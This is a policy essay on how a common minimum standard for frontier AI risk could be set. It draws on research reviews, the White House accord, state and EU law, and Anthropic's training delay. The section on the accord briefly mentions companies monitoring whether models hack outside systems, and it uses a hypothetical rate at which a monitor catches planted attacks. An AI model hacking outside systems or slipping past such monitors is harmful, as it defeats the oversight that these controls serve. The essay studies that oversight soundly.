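People often say there is no common standard because the science isn't ready. An April 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues makes it possible to check how much that explains, because it lists 39 open problems in managing the risks of frontier AI and labels all but one by type.

| Label | Number of problems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of scientific or technical consensus | 8 | Keeping capability tests valid as models improve; giving outside assessors enough access without exposing secrets |
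| Conflict with established risk management | 18 | Tying criteria for acceptable risk to actual harms; combining very different risks into one verdict |
| Poor implementation | 12 | Applying criteria consistently across companies; making outside assessors independent |

By these labels, a lack of consensus accounts for only about a fifth of the problems. The counts are a rough guide at best, because Ziosi and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete. They also warn that an area may have few listed problems because nobody understands it well enough to describe them.

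Companies and regulators could make progress on many of the 12 implementation problems now, without a scientific breakthrough. For example, developers often use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and some researchers suspect that companies largely lack procedures for deciding when this is safe. Only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response. In the standard documents that accompany models, developers are especially likely to leave the sections on limitations and evaluation blank.

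The largest group contains 18 problems in which frontier AI doesn't fit the methods of older industries, which usually assume a product with a known purpose and a record of past failures. More data would help with some of these, but others require people to choose a new procedure. For instance, Ziosi and colleagues ask whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, or whether lower risks elsewhere can compensate for it.

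Some of the labels that Ziosi and colleagues use seem too optimistic. They classify the inconsistent use of criteria for acceptable risk as poor implementation, a label they reserve for shortcomings that persist "despite consensus and alignment". But companies can't consistently apply a criterion they have never agreed on. Ziosi and colleagues also list the baseline for marginal risk under implementation, though developers haven't agreed on that either and choose different baselines.

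The classification also has no label for disagreements about values. It lists the question of how to define acceptable risk as a conflict with established risk management, which suggests that AI developers could adapt a method from older industries. Those industries have methods for applying a limit, but someone first had to decide how many deaths were tolerable.

### A climate panel for AI

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani says he thinks the field lacks a proper process for reaching scientific consensus on AI policy. Many people produce evidence, and the International AI Safety Report summarizes it, but Bommasani found no established body that tries to get scientists to agree on what the evidence implies. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on this role. More than 16,000 people attended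 in person in 2024, and the conference has a strong reputation outside the field.

The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. As Bommasani describes it, the process works like this:

1. Governments and organizations nominate experts. A supervising bureau chooses authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines.
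2. The authors join working groups on the physical science, the impacts of climate change, or ways to limit it. They meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting.
3. Where they can't agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods. They can also set out rival interpretations and attach comments from dissenters.
4. Outside experts review several drafts.
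5. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

The IPCC tries to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start with inexpensive trials. A working group could meet throughout the year, a special track could invite papers that compare conflicting evidence, and the conference could hold debates and survey attendees before and afterward.

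Two of Bommasani's examples are directly relevant to a minimum standard. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to evaluate models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", and scientists could try to agree on which evaluations qualify. They could also compare possible triggers for regulation. Training compute is easy to measure but may be a poor proxy for risk, while data on how people use a model may reflect the risk better but are harder to collect.

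One objection is that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani answers that NeurIPS already shapes scientific consensus through peer review, and that the proposed topics depend mainly on technical expertise. This is convincing for questions such as which tests to trust. It also limits what the process could achieve, because Bommasani accepts that even how much developers should have to spend on testing goes beyond science. The acceptable chance of a catastrophe must also go beyond science.

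Another objection is that AI researchers are too divided. Bommasani replies that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, and that people with opposing views can still agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. That is plausible when the question is whether a benchmark is valid, but less so for unprecedented catastrophes, because researchers may see no evidence that would change their minds until it is too late.

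The AI industry's influence is a more practical worry. Companies help fund NeurIPS, and many of their employees attend it or help run it. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But a company's researchers could influence a rule that decides whether their employer may release its main product, which matters far more than a reviewer favoring a friend's paper. The conflict-of-interest rules would have to be much stricter, perhaps barring company researchers from drafting or voting on conclusions that affect their employer while still letting them submit evidence.

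Critics of the IPCC say its reports may leave out or play down extreme outcomes because authors can agree most easily on expected outcomes with numerical estimates. If four in five experts gave a catastrophe an 8% chance and the fifth gave it 75%, a panel looking for a common figure might settle near 8%, and policymakers would not learn that a fifth of the experts thought a catastrophe likely. This problem matters especially for AI because experts disagree most about its extreme risks, as Bommasani notes in acknowledging the criticism. A panel on AI would therefore need to publish the full range of estimates and the reasons for the highest and lowest, even where most members agree.

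Since Bommasani wrote the proposal, the UN has formed an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, also inspired by the IPCC. Bommasani added a note that the panel's exact function was still unclear.

### Wording that everyone can sign

The closest thing to a scientific consensus document on AI safety is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University, and staff of several government institutes. A planning committee wrote the first draft, and the participants commented on it over several rounds. Song, Xue and colleagues describe the document as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus".

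The agreement concerns what researchers should study, namely how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems, and monitor and control systems after deployment. Song and colleagues list better risk thresholds as a research topic and suggest that even competitors may want to cooperate on "carefully defined risk thresholds". But they don't propose any thresholds, and they exclude research on AI policy. A participant could support this research agenda while thinking that current models are perfectly safe, or that nobody should have released them.

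The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews the evidence on what AI systems can do, which harms have occurred and how well safeguards work. It makes no specific policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. Under its disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. The number of countries involved therefore doesn't show that they agree on every finding.

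Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Almost anyone can accept this description, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough. The answer depends partly on how someone weighs S against D.

| | Singapore Consensus | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
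|---|---|---|
| What it offers | Shared research priorities | A summary of the evidence |
| Who stands behind it | Participants in a personal capacity | A chair and writing team, after wide review |
| What it says about thresholds | Researchers should develop them | No recommended limit |
| What it leaves open | Which policies to adopt | When the evidence justifies action |

Shared wording can make experts seem to agree more than they do, as with the term "marginal risk". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bommasani quotes, found "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of greater openness in AI by their marginal risk. Experts still disagreed about how large that risk was. They could also disagree about how to calculate it, since developers use different baselines. Two people who accepted marginal risk as the test could therefore reach opposite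 conclusions about releasing a model's weights.

Broad wording can help rivals start working together. Researchers from China and the United States may share methods for testing a model long before their governments could agree on a limit on risk. If participants in Singapore had insisted on a pass mark, they might not have produced a document at all. Broad wording also gives researchers questions to work on, and some of the answers may later narrow the disagreement about risk.

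Experts may all sign the same minimum standard and still disagree about which systems pass, which is the important disagreement for such a standard. Organizers could reveal this disagreement before publication by asking signatories to apply the text to the same few hypothetical models. For each model, signatories would decide whether to release it, restrict it or hold it back, and name a result that would change their decision. The working group on biological evaluations is planning a similar exercise.

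Suppose all the signatories accept the words "no unacceptable risk", but half would release a model and half would hold it back. If they gave different probabilities of harm, the organizers could look for an experiment that would narrow the gap. If they trusted different tests, researchers could compare how well those tests predict performance on realistic tasks. If they agreed about the evidence but not about how much risk to take, more research would not help, and someone would have to choose. Some researchers therefore want to put the question to panels that include the public.

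## Who sets the minimum and whether it holds under competition

Researchers may one day show that a model adds one successful attack every fifty years, but they can't determine from their expertise alone whether the likely victims should accept that risk. *ISO/IEC Guide 51* (2014), which international committees use to write safety standards, defines tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Somebody has to decide what those values imply for frontier AI, and then make sure companies follow that decision even when they could win customers by ignoring it.

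### Companies, committees, governments and citizens

Companies know their models best and can act fastest. No legislature could have paused Astra's training as quickly as OpenAI did in August. But a cyberattack or an epidemic would mostly harm people who are neither customers nor shareholders, so a company bears the cost of a delay but only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose a delay would cost $1 billion (S) and a disaster $100 billion (D). Under the rule p > S / (S + D), society should hold the model back if the probability of danger is above about 1%. If the company would lose at most $10 billion in a disaster, holding the model back is in its own interest only if the probability is above about 9%.

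Letting companies set the minimum also produces several minimums. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) acknowledges that developers choose different safeguards partly because they have different "target levels of residual risk".

Standards bodies bring together engineers from rival firms to write standards that regulators in many countries can adopt. These bodies can also revise their standards without waiting for a legislature. But they are slow, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that the existing international standards for managing AI risk mostly address narrow systems and predate frontier AI. Large companies can also afford to send more people to more meetings than a university or a patients' group can. Standards committees are therefore a good place to decide how to run a test, but not how many deaths are tolerable.

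Only a government can impose a minimum standard on a company that disagrees, and voters can replace a government whose choices they dislike. But officials may know less than the companies they regulate, and may want those companies' models for their own armed forces. Governments can also lose expertise between administrations. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) notes that the U.S. government's AI testing center has changed its name twice, and predicts that Congress will ask how changes in staff and leadership have affected the center's capacity and independence.

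A public panel would try to find out what people accept once they have heard the evidence. Organizers choose members at random so that the group resembles the population. The members question experts who disagree, discuss what they have heard, and make a recommendation. NICE, which assesses medical treatments for England's health service, began something similar in 2002. Its Citizens Council of 30 members of the public advised on value judgments, such as whether to spend more to save someone in immediate danger, while expert committees assessed the evidence on each treatment.

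Few people have a firm view on whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is acceptable. A panel on AI would do better to consider a specific choice, such as whether to wait six months for a useful medical tool if waiting cut the yearly chance of a major attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The organizers would still choose the experts and the wording, and a different panel might answer differently. If 60 of 100 members prefer to wait, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole population who would prefer to wait is about 50% to 70%. The members are also unelected, so a panel is better suited to advising a government than to replacing it. Officials who depart from its advice could be required to explain why.

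Companies now largely decide how much risk is acceptable, how to test for it, and how to pass the tests. Dividing these jobs among several groups seems better. A government could choose the acceptable risk after hearing from a panel, standards bodies could turn that choice into tests, and companies could find the cheapest way to pass them.

### What a rival's model excuses

Competition affects release decisions mainly through the baseline used to measure marginal risk. If that baseline is what rivals already offer, a company can make a good argument for releasing even a dangerous model.

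Suppose criminals would use a new model in 100 successful attacks a year, but 95 would happen anyway because the criminals would switch to an equally capable model from another company. Withholding the new model would prevent only five attacks. It would also deprive honest users of the model, including people who defend networks, and might send customers to a less careful company. In the rule for a halt by one party, f × p × D > (1 − p) × S, the fraction of the harm prevented, f, is 0.05 in this case. If D is 99 times S, withholding the model is worthwhile only if the probability of danger, p, is above about 17%. If withholding prevented all the harm, the threshold would be 1%.

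The argument holds only if the rival's model is a real substitute, meaning that it is about as capable, the same attackers can get it, and its safeguards are no harder to defeat. A developer can't justify publishing its model's weights by pointing to a rival model that only vetted customers can use. The rival can also improve its filters later, but nobody can recall published weights.

A harder problem arises when every company makes the same argument. Suppose three companies finish equally capable models in the same week, and 60 attacks a year will follow if at least one is released. Each company can correctly calculate that its own release adds no attacks, because the other two models will be available anyway. All three release their models, and the 60 attacks happen. A rule that binds all three companies would prevent the attacks.

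A limit on marginal risk can also let total risk rise over time. Suppose a rule lets each new model add up to 10% to the risk from the models already available. After eight releases that each add the full 10%, the risk is 1.1^8 ≈ 2.14 times its starting level, even though every model passed. If four companies each release two models a year and count one another's models in the baseline, this can happen in one year. With a fixed baseline and a total allowance of 10%, the eight releases could each add only about 1.2%, since 1.1^(1/8) ≈ 1.012.

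Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all let rivals' conduct affect what they require of themselves. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them.

OpenAI's clause usefully requires the company to remain more protective than the rival. If two companies both followed it, neither could use it to undercut the other. But a third company with no such rule could lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. A common minimum would limit how far they could lower them.

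### The White House accord

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that included testing their models with outside help. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The Trump administration has also preferred voluntary measures. A June 2026 executive order gave national security agencies a way to examine the models with the strongest cyber capabilities before release. But Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies can decline to take part, and that the order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch.

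On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. (Later statements list SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI.) The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack outside systems. An internal team checks the monitoring, an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent board members oversees the results.

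The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's task force agreed on five, as Stan reports.

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must be finished |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | When all the controls must be working |
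| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | What the standards must contain |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping to the accord | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

The companies will write the standards themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), the task force will now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's phrase "minimum internal standards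 for internal controls", which leaves unclear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write their own.

The auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An audit of this kind can therefore expose a broken control, but it can't show that the company's target is inadequate. Suppose one company intends its monitor to catch 80% of planted attacks, and an auditor finds that it catches 81%. Another company intends its monitor to catch 99%, and it catches 97%. The first company passes and the second fails, although the second has the better monitor.

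If an audit finds a failure, the internal team is supposed to fix it, and the board committee is supposed to make sure the team does. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) notes that the accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Customers might therefore never learn that a company had failed an audit.

Leaders of the task force used tougher language in October, warning companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the task force's first official meeting, on 15 October, discussed no new laws or rules. It started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The companies' own standards are due about two weeks before that period ends, so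 the government may be reacting to a minimum the industry has already written.

Public promises can still have legal effects. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its chairman helps lead the task force. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring its terms would risk FTC action, though one that openly adopted weak standards would probably be safer.

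Two prominent criticisms of the accord come from people who sell audits. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, a firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules on auditors, partly to protect careful firms from competitors who undercut them.

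Stricter qualifications would bring business to firms like Schellman, which is a reason for some caution about the proposed remedy. The complaint seems right, and it is easy to check because the accord is only two pages long. Desai also warns against making audits too expensive for smaller developers, which someone interested only in fees would not do. But even a fully independent auditor would still be checking whether the company did what it intended to do.

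The accord's advantages are that it took effect much faster than a law could have, covers six rivals, and includes models that companies use only internally, since the monitoring applies during training as well as after release. Some of these companies may not have had every layer before, so the accord sets a modest common minimum for the structures a company must have, but it sets no common limit on how much risk a company may take. The signatories don't include Microsoft or Amazon, which also have frontier safety policies, or any Chinese developer.

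### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

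Each company chooses its own thresholds in this framework. A company with a lax threshold can therefore comply fully, while one that sets a strict threshold and narrowly misses it may break the law. This gives careful companies a reason to promise less, much as WilmerHale's advice suggests. But the law also requires companies to publish and justify significant changes to their frameworks, which makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly.

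New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar design. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a state office to oversee them. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have set a common but vague minimum, and later amendments removed it.

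In Europe, companies that sign the *Code of Practice* (2025) must define tiers for each systemic risk. They usually base the tiers on what a model can do, and must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. A company then explains which tiers it considers acceptable and why, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks even if they decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. If the Commission rejected one company's acceptance criteria as too lax and published its reasons, other companies would learn where the minimum lies, and a common standard could develop case by case.

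Three proposals in the U.S. Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

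| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What companies must all do | Common limit on risk, or the company's own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Have four layers of control | The company's own |
| SB 53 | In force | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents | The company's own |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reporting | The company's own |
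| EU Code of Practice | Optional way to comply with a binding law | Follow a shared process with a safety margin | The company's own, unless the Commission intervenes |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Undergo evaluation | The regulator could block models, but without binding standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Get approval before release | Common, if the regulator publishes its criteria |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Admit government evaluators | Common, if the regulator sets limits |

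A regulator can have the power to block a model without setting a minimum standard. If it publishes no criteria, it might approve one model and block a similar one, leaving companies to guess why. It could still stop an obviously dangerous release, which SB 53 gives California no direct power to do.

Companies also influence what governments require. In October, The Next Web reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed principles for stronger legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists these principles, which include giving evaluators the same kind of access as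 employees and setting a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement.

Some governments have started by making demands of the possible victims instead of the developers. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. This approach needs no agreement about which models are too dangerous, and it helps against models from any country. It does little against dangers that no such regulator can prepare the victims for, such as a new pathogen.

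### What one company's delay achieves

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had imposed a stricter rule on itself by postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that no incident prompted the delay and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where U.S. companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, according to a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

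Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies AI timelines, modeled the effect of the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). They estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

An invented example shows how a six-week delay by one company can postpone the danger by only a few days. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of being the first company to build a dangerous system, and the next company would be ten days behind. If Anthropic would have been first, its delay postpones the danger by ten days, because the rival then gets there first. If a rival would have been first, the delay changes nothing. The expected postponement is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 days. It would be the same if Anthropic waited six months.

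The forecast covers only when dangerous capabilities first appear, not how likely Anthropic's next model is to be stolen or to misbehave. Better security and alignment could reduce both risks even if no other company changes its plans. The delay also shows that a leading developer can wait, which makes it harder for rivals to claim that a short pause is impossible.

Outsiders can see how long Anthropic waited, but they can't easily tell how much safer the next model will be. Amodei describes the new requirement as "a higher standard of alignment and security", which is too vague for a regulator to apply to another company. If Anthropic published the tests its security and its model had to pass before training could begin, others could see what the delay achieved and could copy or criticize the tests.

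The delay could be much longer if every U.S. company had to wait. Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead were six months and all American developers paused for six weeks, no Chinese company would overtake them during that time, so the pause could delay dangerous capabilities by up to six weeks. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers would keep working on other parts of the problem, but it would still be far more than two or three days.

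Some people inside the companies want this kind of common rule. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI signed an open letter calling for the ability to slow frontier development deliberately, and Anthropic endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The AI Futures Project thinks the U.S. government could already require American companies to pace their development, with little setup time. If so, the obstacle is mainly political. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

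A pause longer than the American lead would need agreement from other countries, above all China. One possible starting point is the "Manchester Compact", which Britain plans to seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include China and the United States. The Prime Minister's Office announced the plan on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

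Rivals can more easily sign on to principles, but a promise that humans will always keep control has the same difficulty as the Beijing red lines. One government could accept a person clicking "approve" 400 times a day, while another could require that person to understand each decision. The disclosure duties look more promising as a first minimum because countries could agree on which incidents companies must report, and how quickly, without first agreeing on an acceptable chance of catastrophe. But each government would have to be willing to penalize its own companies for hiding an incident, even when that would benefit a foreign competitor.
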